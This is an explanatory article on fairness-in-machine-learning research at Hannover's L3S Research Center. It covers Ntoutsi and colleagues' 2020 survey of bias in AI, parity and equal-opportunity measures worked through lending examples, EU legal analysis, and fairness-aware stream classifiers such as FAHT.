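# Fairness research at the L3S Research Center and the Ntoutsi survey of bias in AI

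## Who did this work, and what do they mean by a fair classifier?

Leibniz University Hannover and the Technical University of Braunschweig jointly run the L3S Research Center, an artificial intelligence institute in the German state of Lower Saxony. From about 2018, a group there under the computer scientist Eirini Ntoutsi published a series of papers on fairness in machine learning. This field studies how programs that learn from past data come to disadvantage people by sex, race or age, and how to reduce the harm. The group's best-known publication is a 23-author survey of bias in AI from 2020. The group's most distinctive technical work is a family of methods that keep a classifier fair as new data arrive. A classifier is a program that uses a rule learned from earlier cases to sort new ones into classes, for instance loan applications into "grant" and "reject".

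### The institute and the people

L3S opened in 2001 as the Learning Lab Lower Saxony and became known for web research before it turned to machine learning. Its profile, *Excellent Research Made in Lower Saxony*, reports around 200 researchers, including lawyers, philosophers and sociologists. Wolfgang Nejdl, a founding member, led the centre for more than two decades. In January 2026 L3S (2026) announced that Bodo Rosenhahn had succeeded him as executive director, though Nejdl remains one of three directors. Rosenhahn also co-wrote a 2020 paper on fair neural networks with Ntoutsi.

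Ntoutsi worked on changing data before turning to fairness. In a 2022 Universität der Bundeswehr München interview, *Strengthening CODE's AI Expertise*, Ntoutsi described doctoral work in Piraeus on measuring how similar two learned models are, which helps to track a model as its data evolve, and later work in Munich on data streams. Ntoutsi moved to Hannover in 2016. Vasileios Iosifidis wrote a doctoral thesis there, *Semi-supervised learning and fairness-aware learning under class imbalance*, which criticizes existing fairness methods for aiming at a low overall error rate and so making many errors on the rarer class.

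The funding reflects the same path. The German Research Foundation funded *AdaFair* (2019), one of the main methods by Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, through a project on classifying streams of opinions. The acknowledgements cite a second project, BIAS, only as inspiration. BIAS brought together philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, and the Volkswagen Foundation funded it from December 2018 to December 2022. Iosifidis is first author of four of the five papers dated 2018 or 2019 on AIML's *BIAS* page, which Ntoutsi's current laboratory maintains.

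L3S also ran a wider European project, NoBIAS ("Artificial Intelligence without Bias"), with Nejdl as coordinator. It was a doctoral network under the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme and trained 15 early-stage researchers in computer science, law and social science. It began on 1 January 2020. L3S's *NoBIAS* page gives its end date as 30 December 2023, but *Policy Advice and Best Practices on Bias and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, by network researchers Alvarez, Bringas-Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024), gives June 2024.

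The partner lists also differ slightly. L3S lists nine institutions: Leibniz University Hannover, the universities of Pisa, Southampton, Leuven and Klagenfurt, the Open University in Britain, the social-science institute GESIS, the Greek research centre CERTH and the German credit bureau Schufa. The NoBIAS website lists eight, in five countries, plus ten associated partners such as banks. Klagenfurt was probably added later, since the other eight all had authors on the 2020 survey.

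Ntoutsi left Hannover in 2021 for a chair at the Free University Berlin and has been a professor at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich since August 2022. L3S still lists Ntoutsi as a member, though its *Prof. Dr. Eirini Ntoutsi* page shows no current projects there. Papers up to 2021 are therefore clearly L3S work. Ntoutsi wrote the later ones as an L3S member with a laboratory elsewhere, sometimes with students who stayed in Hannover.

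### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not discriminate. It divides people into a protected group, which is at risk of discrimination, and an unprotected group. Which group needs protection depends on the setting. Ntoutsi's lecture primer *Bias & Fairness in AI Systems* (2025) gives the examples of women in IT hiring and men in early childhood education. The L3S stream papers treat the attribute as having two values, a simplification that Ntoutsi now criticises because it leaves out non-binary and multiracial people and can make fairness scores misleading.

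In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues explained why deleting a protected attribute from the data, which they called "fairness through blindness", fails. Other features together often carry the same information, so a model can in effect reconstruct the attribute. A long record of someone's online activity, for example, may reveal their sexual orientation. This is called redundant encoding, and a feature that stands in for a protected attribute is called a proxy.

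Both L3S groups use Amazon's same-day delivery as their example. Bloomberg compared the delivery areas with US census data and found that the service excluded mostly Black postcodes in six major cities. Amazon replied that its model did not use race. According to Ntoutsi, it chose areas by their share of Prime subscribers and their distance from a warehouse, which was enough to exclude Boston's Roxbury.

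Deleting the sensitive attribute also makes it impossible to compute how the two groups fare, and several repair methods need the attribute during training. Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* that keeping sensitive features may help in designing fair models. Whether the law lets a company collect them is a separate question. According to *Fairness awareness training helps researchers reduce AI bias*, an article on the EU's research portal CORDIS, one NoBIAS researcher concluded that collecting racial data is possible if its stated purpose is only to reduce an algorithm's bias and the selection does not use it. This is a project manager's summary of one legal analysis, so it is weak support for a general rule.

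### Two ways to measure the gap

Computer scientists have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness. The L3S methods mostly use two, and both compare rates between groups. The outcome counted is called the positive class and is usually the desirable one, such as getting a loan.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, measure the departure from it as

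parity gap = P(predicted positive | unprotected) − P(predicted positive | protected).

The gap runs from −1 to 1. Zero means equal rates, a positive value means the protected group does worse, and a negative value means the unprotected group does worse.

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label is positive, here those who would in fact repay:

equal-opportunity gap = P(predicted positive | unprotected, truly positive) − P(predicted positive | protected, truly positive).

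A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 men and 400 women. It accepts 300 of the men and 100 of the women, so the parity gap is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. Among qualified applicants, it accepts 272 of 320 men and 96 of 160 women, so the equal-opportunity gap is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. The two gaps happen to be equal, but different remedies reduce them. In the table below, only the set of accepted women changes.

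| What the lender does | Women accepted: qualified + unqualified | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 96 + 4 = 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts 40 more qualified women | 136 + 4 = 140 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Accepts 100 more unqualified women | 96 + 104 = 200 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Accepts 40 more qualified and 60 more unqualified women | 136 + 64 = 200 | 0 | 0 |

The second row has no equal-opportunity gap but still has a statistical parity gap. The third row has no parity gap but still has an equal-opportunity gap. The third result is absurd, because the lender meets statistical parity without accepting any more women who would repay. Statistical parity allows this because it ignores true labels.

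Both gaps are closed in the last row, but the lender now accepts 64 of the 240 unqualified women (27%) and only 28 of the 280 unqualified men (10%). A third measure, predictive equality, compares how often each group's truly negative cases receive a negative prediction, and that gap is now 0.17. Any group's acceptance rate depends on how the classifier treats its qualified and unqualified members and how many of each there are. Here 53% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified. If the lender accepted qualified women at the rate it now accepts qualified men, and unqualified women at the rate it now accepts unqualified men, it would accept 40% of the women, leaving a parity gap of 0.10.

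That is the main argument for equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A perfect classifier always satisfies equal opportunity, but it would leave the lender with a parity gap of 0.13, so the lender would have to introduce errors deliberately to enforce parity.

This argument depends on accurate labels, though. If "qualified" means approved by earlier loan officers who undervalued women, the women they wrongly turned down are not counted as qualified, and closing the equal-opportunity gap does nothing for them. Alvarez and colleagues go further and call the ground truth "a myth" in an unjust society. Parity does not depend on those officers' decisions. Neither formula can establish whether the labels are reliable, so which measure to prefer depends on how far one trusts them.

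Both measures also rate a lender that rejects everybody as perfectly fair, since its parity gap and equal-opportunity gap are both zero. This matters most under class imbalance, when one label is much rarer than the other. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants were qualified, rejecting everybody would be 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive cases (here 0%) and on negative cases (100%), would be only 50%, no better than tossing a coin. A fairness score from an imbalanced dataset therefore means little unless balanced accuracy or a similar measure is reported with it.

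### Three places to intervene

Engineers can act on the data, on the learning algorithm or on the finished model.

Pre-processing changes the training data. The lender might relabel some borderline women in its records from "reject" to "grant" and some borderline men the other way, or give the records of accepted women more weight. Any learning algorithm can then train on the changed data. However, Ntoutsi notes that most such methods are rules of thumb whose effect on the final model is hard to control. The group's first stream method, from 2019, uses pre-processing.

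In-processing methods, such as AdaFair, change the learning algorithm to reduce the fairness gap as well as errors. They often do better than repairing the data, but each works only with a particular kind of learner.

Post-processing adjusts a model's outputs and leaves the data and training alone. For example, the lender could keep its credit scores but set a slightly lower approval cutoff for women than for men. FABBOO, the group's 2021 method for data streams, shifts the decision boundary this way and also reweights cases during training.

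With the lower threshold for women, two applicants with the same score could get different answers because of their sex, so the choice is more than technical. In the CORDIS interview, Nejdl raised the open question of whether such technical corrections comply with the law.

### When the applicants change

Most work on fairness before 2019 assumed training a fair model once on a fixed dataset and then using it. But the applications a lender receives form a data stream. They arrive one after another for years, with no fixed end, and the lender has to update its model while using it.

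Researchers usually score a stream classifier by test-then-train evaluation. When a loan application arrives, the current model predicts whether the applicant will repay. Once the true answer is known, the model learns from it before the next application comes in, so it is never scored on a case it has already seen. This procedure suits experiments better than lending, because real loans take years to repay and a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have paid. In the L3S experiments, the true label arrives promptly for everyone.

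Over the years the applicants change, and so does what their features mean. This is called concept drift, and it occurs when the joint distribution of features and labels differs between two points in time. Iosifidis and colleagues single out what they call real drift, a change in P(label | features), where the correct answer for the same application is now different. *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi, 2019) gives the example of the EU's labour market, where refugee arrivals and internal migration had changed the non-native population within a few years.

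A model can become unfair under drift even if nobody changes it. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, where both gaps were zero, part-time work signaled a high risk of default and more women than men worked part-time. Part-time jobs then become more secure, and 40 of the women the model rejects, who would once have defaulted, would now repay. There are now 200 qualified women, and the model still accepts only 136 of them, or 68%. If nothing has changed for the men, the equal-opportunity gap rises from 0 to 0.17. The parity gap stays at zero because the model's decisions are the same, so a lender that monitored only parity would miss the change. A change in who applies can instead open the parity gap, for example if more young women with short credit histories apply and the model rejects most of them, even though each feature still signals the same risk.

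Updating the model is the standard response to drift, but it does not restore fairness by itself. An ordinary update aims at accuracy, so it moves the decision boundary to wherever it produces the fewest errors. If most of the people in the stream are men, the new boundary can easily suit men better than women. Ntoutsi gives the extreme case of a classifier that has high overall accuracy but rejects every woman. Iosifidis and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be a permanent requirement that the learner keeps checking as the stream continues.

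The size of the problem in actual lending is harder to establish. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports fairness audits over several test years. The model's architecture stayed the same, but the parity gap by race ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 and the equal-opportunity gap from 0.01 to 0.08. This supports the mechanism, and equal opportunity moved more than parity, as in the example above. However, the largest shifts fell in 2020–2021, years for which the study simulated a recession, so the result gives little evidence of how far a real bank's gaps would drift.

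## What does the 2020 survey say, and how has it been received?

The journal *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* accepted the survey on 31 December 2019, the day before the NoBIAS network officially started, and put it online on 3 February 2020. Ntoutsi and colleagues wrote it with NoBIAS funding, and at 14 pages it is short for a survey with 23 authors. Most of them are computer scientists, but Tina Krügel and Christian Heinze are lawyers, and Klaus Broelemann and Gjergji Kasneci worked at the credit bureau Schufa. The credit scores Schufa sells raise the problems the survey discusses.

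Ntoutsi and colleagues define bias as the inclination or prejudice of an AI system's decision for or against a person or group, "especially in a way considered to be unfair". Their abstract instead uses the word for problems in gathering or processing data that might lead to prejudiced decisions. A lender that decides fairly despite skewed records would be biased only in the second sense. The difference matters when a company says it has removed bias from its system, because it may have changed the data without checking the decisions.

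Ntoutsi and colleagues also call it naive to expect technology alone to solve bias in AI, since the causes are not only technological. They ask for definitions of fairness that society accepts, and for attention to how interventions affect each group in the long run.

### Understanding bias

The first part of the survey starts with institutions, which can favour some groups without anyone intending it, because the majority follows existing rules. Algorithms reproduce these biases and also favour whatever is easy to count. The survey's example is Twitter, whose role in society researchers overemphasised partly because its data were easy to get.

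Proxies in the data can cause harm. Suppose members of a minority and aggressive drivers both tend to like red cars. An insurer that raises premiums for red cars then charges the minority more, however carefully its members drive. Ntoutsi and colleagues recommend studying which variables cause which.

The other way bias enters is through unrepresentative data. Many large datasets are by-products of some other activity, so nobody sampled the people in them to be representative. Having too few or too many records can harm a group. Too few can make face recognition work worse on darker-skinned women. An example of too many is when police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily and so record more drug arrests there, and a model trained on those arrests leads them to send more patrols to the same streets.

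In 2025 Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues found that this second route, underrepresentation, leads to discrimination less readily than researchers usually assume, and that proxies combined with biased labels can do far more damage. If that holds for lending, collecting more records of women would help less than correcting the records of women whom loan officers wrongly turned down.

The survey sorts definitions of fairness into five families, following an earlier scheme by Verma and Rubin. Statistical parity belongs to the first family and equal opportunity to the second.

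| Family | What it uses | Example for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Decisions only | Statistical parity: the lender accepts the same share of men and women |
| Predicted and actual outcome | Decisions and true labels | Equalized odds: it makes each kind of error equally often for both groups |
| Predicted probabilities and actual outcome | Scores and true labels | Calibration: among applicants with the same score, the same share of men and women repay |
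| Similarity-based | Pairs of individuals | Fairness through awareness: applicants with similar finances get similar decisions |
| Causal reasoning | A diagram of causes and effects | Counterfactual fairness: a woman would get the same decision had she been a man |

The last two families ask for something that a dataset does not contain. The similarity-based condition, in its usual form, is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

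where d is the distance between applicants x and y, and D is the distance between the decisions M(x) and M(y) that the model gives them. Somebody has to choose d. Whether five years of steady employment make up for one missed payment is a judgement, and Ntoutsi noted in the 2025 lecture that society or the law may not accept the answer. Causal definitions need an agreed diagram, which is no easier to get.

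A lender cannot adopt every definition of fairness at once. According to the same lecture, some of the group measures are mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases, such as when the model makes no mistakes. Ntoutsi and colleagues therefore treat the definition of fairness as an open problem, and add that what counts as fair varies between countries and over time.

### Mitigating bias

The second part covers the three places to intervene: data, algorithm and finished model. One example of each shows how differently they work.

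For pre-processing, the authors cite a relabelling method by Kamiran and Calders, often known as massaging. Take the earlier lender, which accepted 300 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women. The method relabels n rejected women as accepted and n accepted men as rejected, choosing n so that the two rates match:

(300 − n) / 600 = (100 + n) / 400, which gives n = 60.

Both groups now have an acceptance rate of 40%, and the total number of acceptances is still 400. The method chooses whose labels to change by using a ranking model to estimate everyone's chance of acceptance. It relabels the 60 rejected women with the highest chances as accepted and the 60 accepted men with the lowest chances as rejected. This balances the records, but a classifier trained on them may still accept men and women at different rates.

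An in-processing method by Kamishima and colleagues adds a penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × mutual information between decision and protected attribute.

Mutual information measures how much one learns about a person's sex from the decision. It is zero when men and women have the same acceptance rate, so the penalty pushes the model towards statistical parity. The engineer sets the penalty's weight, λ. When λ is zero, the algorithm optimizes only for accuracy. Raising it narrows the gap in acceptance rates but lowers accuracy.

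For post-processing, Kamiran and other colleagues change only the uncertain decisions. If the lender normally accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, it might treat chances between 40% and 60% as uncertain, and accept the women and reject the men in that range. Women then face a 40% cutoff and men a 60% cutoff.

Ntoutsi and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody knew which method was best within each category, or whether combining several would work better than using one. They attributed this to the difficulty of comparing methods designed for different kinds of fairness and different models, and they called for shared datasets and standard tests.

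Research activity since then is easier to document than progress on that question. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) counts 139 publications on mitigation methods at AI venues alone and 19 with more than 500 citations each. Ten of the 15 most cited have implementations in public fairness toolkits. These figures measure attention, and a method may be popular because its code is easy to download. Ntoutsi's 2025 lecture includes a slide stating that in-processing often beats pre-processing, but it cites no benchmark for this. The finding by Ceccon and colleagues gives reason to doubt that any single ranking holds everywhere. A method that rebalances the groups should help most where underrepresentation is the problem, and much less where the labels are wrong.

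### Accounting for bias

The third part is the least familiar because it deals with what people should record and explain. Its first topic is data collection, especially crowdsourcing, in which many paid workers label examples online. Ntoutsi and colleagues point out that workers on a subjective task can agree completely and still all be biased, for example because they share a cultural background. Researchers often take agreement as a sign of quality, so adding more workers from the same background would only make the wrong label look more certain.

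The survey then argues for describing bias formally in ontologies, which are machine-readable vocabularies of concepts and the relations between them, because an uneven distribution is sometimes correct. Lung cancer differs between women and men in its causes, risk factors and outcomes, so a patient dataset with unequal numbers may reflect the disease. Balancing the sexes could erase medically useful information. With a formal description, later users could see why the numbers differ. This is a good argument against automatic rebalancing, though somebody must still find out which imbalances are real before recording them.

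Explanations come last, and can expose a bad rule after training, when the accuracy figures look fine. In a later lecture, Ntoutsi illustrated this with a language classifier that had labelled two documents as hate speech. The explanation lets a reader check how much the names of social groups contributed to that label. The lecture also includes newer documentation practices under this heading, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards, which record how developers built a dataset or model and what it is for.

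### What the lawyers added

The survey's most distinctive feature is the analysis of European law that ends each of its three parts.

The analysis begins with the difficulty of proving discrimination. EU equality law mostly applies after a decision, and a complainant must first present evidence of worse treatment on a prohibited ground. Private companies normally do not have to give reasons, so a rejected loan applicant may have no such evidence. Alvarez and colleagues later added that even access to the model might not be enough. Discrimination cases require showing that a decision was made because of the protected attribute, and AI models often lack the causal information to show this.

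The applicant may find that the lender relied on place of residence and that this excluded mostly one ethnic group. This is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group. But the lender can justify it by showing that it had a legitimate aim and that its means were appropriate and necessary. Ntoutsi and colleagues thought it unclear whether "the model makes economically sound decisions" would be a sufficient defence. This is close to the central question for a credit bureau, because the whole purpose of a score is to predict repayment.

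Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnicity and often requires explicit consent. A lender that wants to repair its model may therefore not be allowed to use the data it needs to measure its gap between ethnic groups. The survey suggests that an exception for substantial public interest could arguably cover debiasing. Article 9 does not list sex or age, so the obstacle is smaller for a lender comparing men with women. Data protection law may not apply to changing a finished model, unless an attacker could extract personal data from the model.

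The survey also found no general legal provision on how developers collect, select or modify data. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a lender's records can be accurate and still come from a badly chosen sample.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills part of that gap. Its Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must examine their datasets for biases likely to cause discrimination, take measures against them, and use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. As adopted, the article also let them process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work, and they had to delete the sensitive data afterwards. This provision addresses the Article 9 problem more directly than the public-interest argument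 did.

The duties have not started yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment, from November 2025, would also have extended the permission on sensitive data beyond high-risk systems. Neither change helps the rejected applicant much, because Article 10 regulates what developers do with data and does not change the problem of proof.

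### What came too late for the survey

The survey's largest omission is large language models, the systems behind chatbots. ChatGPT appeared almost three years after the survey. For text, Ntoutsi and colleagues mainly discuss word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Researchers had found offensive associations with gender and race in these embeddings. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) treats large language models as a standard case alongside credit scoring and criminal justice.

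The literature has also shifted since the survey. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias and classed 151 of them (22%) as work on language models and language processing. The number of papers per year in their collection roughly tripled, from 53 in 2021 to 156 in 2025, so most of these papers are newer than the survey.

The survey defines bias as a property of decisions, so adding a chapter on chatbots would not quite fix this. A chatbot that always describes nurses as women has not rejected anyone, so there are no acceptance rates to compare. Ntoutsi now separates allocative harms, where a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, from representational harms, where it reinforces a demeaning or stereotyped picture of a group. The 2020 definition fits allocative harms much better.

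*Whose fairness?* is also relevant to the warning that fairness differs between countries. Among papers on general fairness and mitigation, which supply the definitions that other areas use, 58% had a first author in the United States and 7% had one in Germany. A survey by an entirely European team that discussed European law in every part was therefore unusual. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their databases favour English-language work and that their figures do not prove that the resulting methods work poorly in other countries.

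### Who uses it, and for what

The survey's most substantial practical use is in Britain. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook that trains civil servants to assess AI projects, cites it in at least six endnotes. The workbook's appendix of fairness techniques includes many of the survey's examples, such as changing how a decision tree splits the data and requiring clusters to represent protected groups equally. It also lists AdaFair, described in almost the same terms as in the survey. The workbook's legal sections draw on the UK Equality Act and human rights law. It seems to use the survey mainly as a catalogue of techniques, and less for the EU legal analysis that makes the survey distinctive.

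Other sources list the 2020 survey without engaging with its argument. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey of systems that combine text with images or other media, includes the 2020 survey in a list of sources sorted by publisher, where it is the only entry under Wiley. The Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security includes it on a resource list under "Movements for Inclusion". Such listings show that people outside computer science come across the survey.

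The 2020 survey's closest contemporary is *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* by Mehrabi and colleagues, computer scientists in California. Their survey lists many more types of bias and reviews methods by machine-learning task, but it has no equivalent of the 2020 survey's European legal analysis. Alvarez and colleagues cite Mehrabi's survey for fairness metrics and the 2020 survey for the aims of the field as a whole.

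That 2024 policy paper also follows the survey's structure. NoBIAS organised its research under the same three headings (understanding, mitigating and accounting for bias), and the paper presents its lessons in that order. The headings may have come from the network's funding application, since the project's plan must have existed before the survey appeared. Law, which the survey covered at the end of each part, becomes a separate layer across all three.

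The policy paper differs from the 2020 survey on where bias comes from. The survey's section on pre-processing calls data "the primary source of bias". Alvarez and colleagues warn of a "hyper-fixation" on that idea and want attention to the whole process, including the exploitation of the workers who label data. Salvatore Ruggieri co-wrote both papers, so this is partly self-criticism. The criticism is fair to the pre-processing section but less so to the survey as a whole, which starts with institutions and discusses how crowd workers introduce bias.

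Ntoutsi has since revised the definition of "bias". The survey briefly mentioned an older, neutral sense of the term in machine learning, the assumptions a model needs to learn anything, but set it aside. In the 2025 lecture, Ntoutsi treats bias as neutral in general and distinguishes three kinds by their effects. Helpful bias, such as a decision tree's assumption that cases can be divided by one feature at a time, lets a system generalise. Problematic bias lowers performance, as when a model trained on grey cats fails to recognise white ones. Harmful bias leads to discrimination against people.

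This is clearer than the survey's definition, and it explains why nobody could build a system without bias. But the difference between problematic and harmful bias is small. A face recognition system trained mostly on white men makes the same technical mistake as the cat model, but the result is discrimination because the system fails on Black women's faces.

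## How did the first L3S methods keep a classifier fair as new data arrived?

In 2019 Ntoutsi co-wrote two papers on fairness in data streams. Iosifidis and colleagues correct the data before a classifier learns from them, while Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, change how a decision tree grows. Neither paper cites the other. Iosifidis and colleagues claimed the first attempt to combine fairness pre-processing with stream classification, and Zhang and Ntoutsi claimed more broadly to be the first to address discrimination in stream classification.

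### Correcting the data chunk by chunk

Iosifidis and colleagues cut the stream into chunks of 1,000 cases. The current model predicts every case in a new chunk, and the method computes the parity gap in those predictions. If the gap exceeds the user's threshold, the method corrects the chunk before the model trains on it.

One possible correction is massaging, the relabelling method described earlier. The number of labels to swap in each direction is

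swaps = (accepted men × all women − accepted women × all men) / chunk size.

If the chunk consists of the earlier lender's 600 men and 400 women, this gives (300 × 400 − 100 × 600) / 1,000 = 60, the same number as before, and both acceptance rates become 0.40. A ranking model trained on the same chunk selects borderline cases for relabelling, because changing their labels should disturb the classifier least.

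The paper is unclear about which counts go into the formula. It defines "accepted" by the model's predictions, but the swaps change the true labels. If the gap is wider in the predictions than in the labels, 60 swaps would be too many to equalise the labels.

The other correction, reweighting, leaves the labels alone and changes how much each case counts in training:

weight = (people of that sex × people with that label) / (chunk size × people with both).

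| Group | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted men | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Rejected men | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Accepted women | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Rejected women | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |

The weighted acceptance rate is again 0.40 for both sexes.

Balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions, so Iosifidis and colleagues tried four ways of updating the model, each combining two choices. The first was whether to keep training the old model when a gap appeared or replace it with a new one trained from the corrected chunk. The second was whether to train on every chunk or only on the corrected ones.

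They tested these on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from a US census survey. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and sex is the protected attribute. The best result came from combining massaging with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new person according to the ten most similar people in the previous chunk. The gap fell from 19% to 4%, while accuracy dropped by almost one point. Massaging probably suits this classifier because the swapped labels feed directly into its predictions. Reweighting had no effect on it because it doesn't use weights. Naive Bayes, another of the four classifiers, kept discriminating even when trained on corrected data.

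The threshold in these experiments was zero, and the gap in a chunk of 1,000 people is almost never exactly zero, so the method corrected nearly every chunk. The experiments therefore show the effect of constant correction, but provide little evidence of whether the method can detect when a correction is needed. Iosifidis and colleagues report, without giving figures, that a higher threshold made the models more accurate and less fair.

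Because real streams were lacking, they also generated one of 200,000 cases. Each combination of group and label was a cloud of points, and at 20 random moments all the clouds shifted at the same time and in the same direction. The gap in the data varied between 0% and 30%. Most of the uncorrected models stayed accurate despite the drift, but they still discriminated, some with a larger gap than the data had. This supports the argument that updating a model does not make it fair. Massaging reduced the gap more than reweighting, and models that kept their history usually did better than models that started again. A corrected Hoeffding tree, the kind of model FAHT also builds on, lost accuracy between the 77th and 90th chunks, when four drifts occurred close together.

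This drift was fairly easy to handle because the clouds moved together. A harder test would move only one group, as in the earlier example of part-time work.

### Growing a tree that counts fairness

A decision tree sorts people by one attribute at a time, such as whether they own a home, until they reach a leaf, where the tree makes its prediction. With a fixed dataset, the algorithm can compare all attributes on all the records before it splits a leaf. When records arrive in a stream, it has to determine when it has enough of them to choose a split.

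The Hoeffding tree, which Domingos and Hulten introduced in 2000, uses a statistical limit for this. The Hoeffding bound limits how far an average over n cases is likely to lie from its long-run value:

bound = √(R² × ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where R is the range of possible scores and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. The tree keeps running counts in each leaf and splits the leaf once the best attribute's lead over the second best exceeds the bound. With a range of 1 and a 1% risk, the bound is 0.11 after 200 cases and 0.05 after 1,000. A lead of 0.08 would therefore justify a split after 1,000 cases but not after 200.

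An ordinary Hoeffding tree scores attributes by information gain, which is how much a split reduces the mixing of labels. FAHT, short for Fairness-Aware Hoeffding Tree, also uses a fairness gain:

fairness gain = |gap before the split| − Σ (branch's share of cases × |gap in the branch|).

The two combine into one score:

- if the fairness gain is not zero, score = information gain × fairness gain;
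- if the fairness gain is zero, score = information gain.

Suppose a leaf holds 50 men, 30 of them accepted, and 50 women, 10 of them accepted. The gap is 0.4. Splitting by home ownership gives:

| Branch | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 24 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Renters | 6 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 0.2 |

The average gap falls to 0.2, so the fairness gain is 0.2. The information gain is 0.256, and the score is 0.256 × 0.2 = 0.051.

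Multiplying makes the scores small, which slows the tree's growth. If the second-best attribute scored zero, a lead of 0.256 would pass the Hoeffding test after about 35 cases, but a lead of 0.051 would need about 875. This may be one reason FAHT grew smaller trees than the ordinary method in the experiments.

The special case for a fairness gain of zero is a flaw. Suppose the tree could instead split by length of employment, with 25 men and 25 women in each branch. Among long-term employees, 20 men and 10 women were accepted, and among the others, 10 men and no women. The gap is still 0.4 in both branches, so the fairness gain is zero and the score is the full information gain, 0.125. A split that leaves the gap unchanged therefore scores higher than one that halves it. If the fairness gain were 0.01, the score would be only 0.001. Exact zeros are rare in real data because they usually require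 men and women to divide between the branches in exactly the same proportions, so the flaw probably had little effect on the published results.

A more serious problem is that fairness gain measures the gap in the labels within each branch, while applicants care about the tree's decisions. If each branch predicts its majority label, the home-ownership tree accepts all owners and rejects all renters. It therefore accepts 30 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women, so the gap is still 0.4. The employment tree accepts 25 of each, so its gap is zero. Fairness gain can reward a split that makes the labels of men and women within a branch more alike by sending most of the men to one branch and most of the women to the other. Later splits may change this, but the formula doesn't ensure that they will.

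Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, kept FAHT's formula, including the special case. For a second tree, designed to handle drift, they introduced a different score:

score = information gain × e^(γ × universal fairness gain),

where γ sets the weight of fairness and changes when accuracy or fairness gets worse. This removes the jump at zero, because e⁰ is 1. But the universal fairness gain subtracts the gap in every branch without weighting it by the branch's size. For the home-ownership split it is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0, so halving the gap earns nothing. An attribute with five values and a gap of only 0.1 in each branch would get −0.1. The new score thus puts attributes with many values at a disadvantage.

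### What FAHT achieved

Zhang and Ntoutsi compared FAHT with an ordinary Hoeffding tree on Adult and on KDD Census, which covers 299,285 people and has almost the same prediction task as Adult.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary tree | FAHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | 83.91% | 81.83% |
| Adult | Parity gap | 22.59% | 16.29% |
| KDD Census | Accuracy | 95.06% | 94.28% |
| KDD Census | Parity gap | 6.84% | 3.20% |

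The paper prints the relative loss of accuracy on KDD Census as 8.20%, but its figures give 0.82%. FAHT clearly improved on an older fairness criterion for decision trees, which left the gap on Adult at 22.61%. Kamiran and colleagues had designed that criterion for fixed datasets.

The KDD Census result is less impressive than it looks, because only 6.2% of the people in that dataset earn more than $50,000. A model that rejected everyone would be 93.8% accurate. The ordinary tree is 1.3 points more accurate than that, and FAHT is 0.5 points more accurate. Neither 2019 paper reports balanced accuracy, which would have shown how many high earners the models missed.

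Zhang and Ntoutsi also counted the women for whom each tree predicted a high income. FAHT raised the number from 837 to 1,050 on Adult but lowered it from 1,787 to 1,388 on KDD Census. The gap on KDD Census still narrowed because the share of men predicted to have a high income fell even more, from about 8% to 4%. The paper uses a significance test on these counts as evidence that FAHT benefits women, but the test can only show that the counts differ, not whether FAHT raised or lowered them.

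On the Adult dataset, FAHT put age at the top of the tree, where the ordinary tree put capital gains. Zhang and Ntoutsi explain that men are more likely to have large capital gains, while income tends to rise with age for both sexes. Their correlations give little support to this explanation, since sex is slightly more correlated with age (0.09) than with capital gains (0.05).

### Streams without time

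The experiments fed FAHT fixed datasets in random order, so every stretch of the stream was a sample of the same population and there was no real drift. They show that FAHT can learn from cases one at a time and end up with a smaller gap, but not that it stays fair when the population changes, which was the reason for building it.

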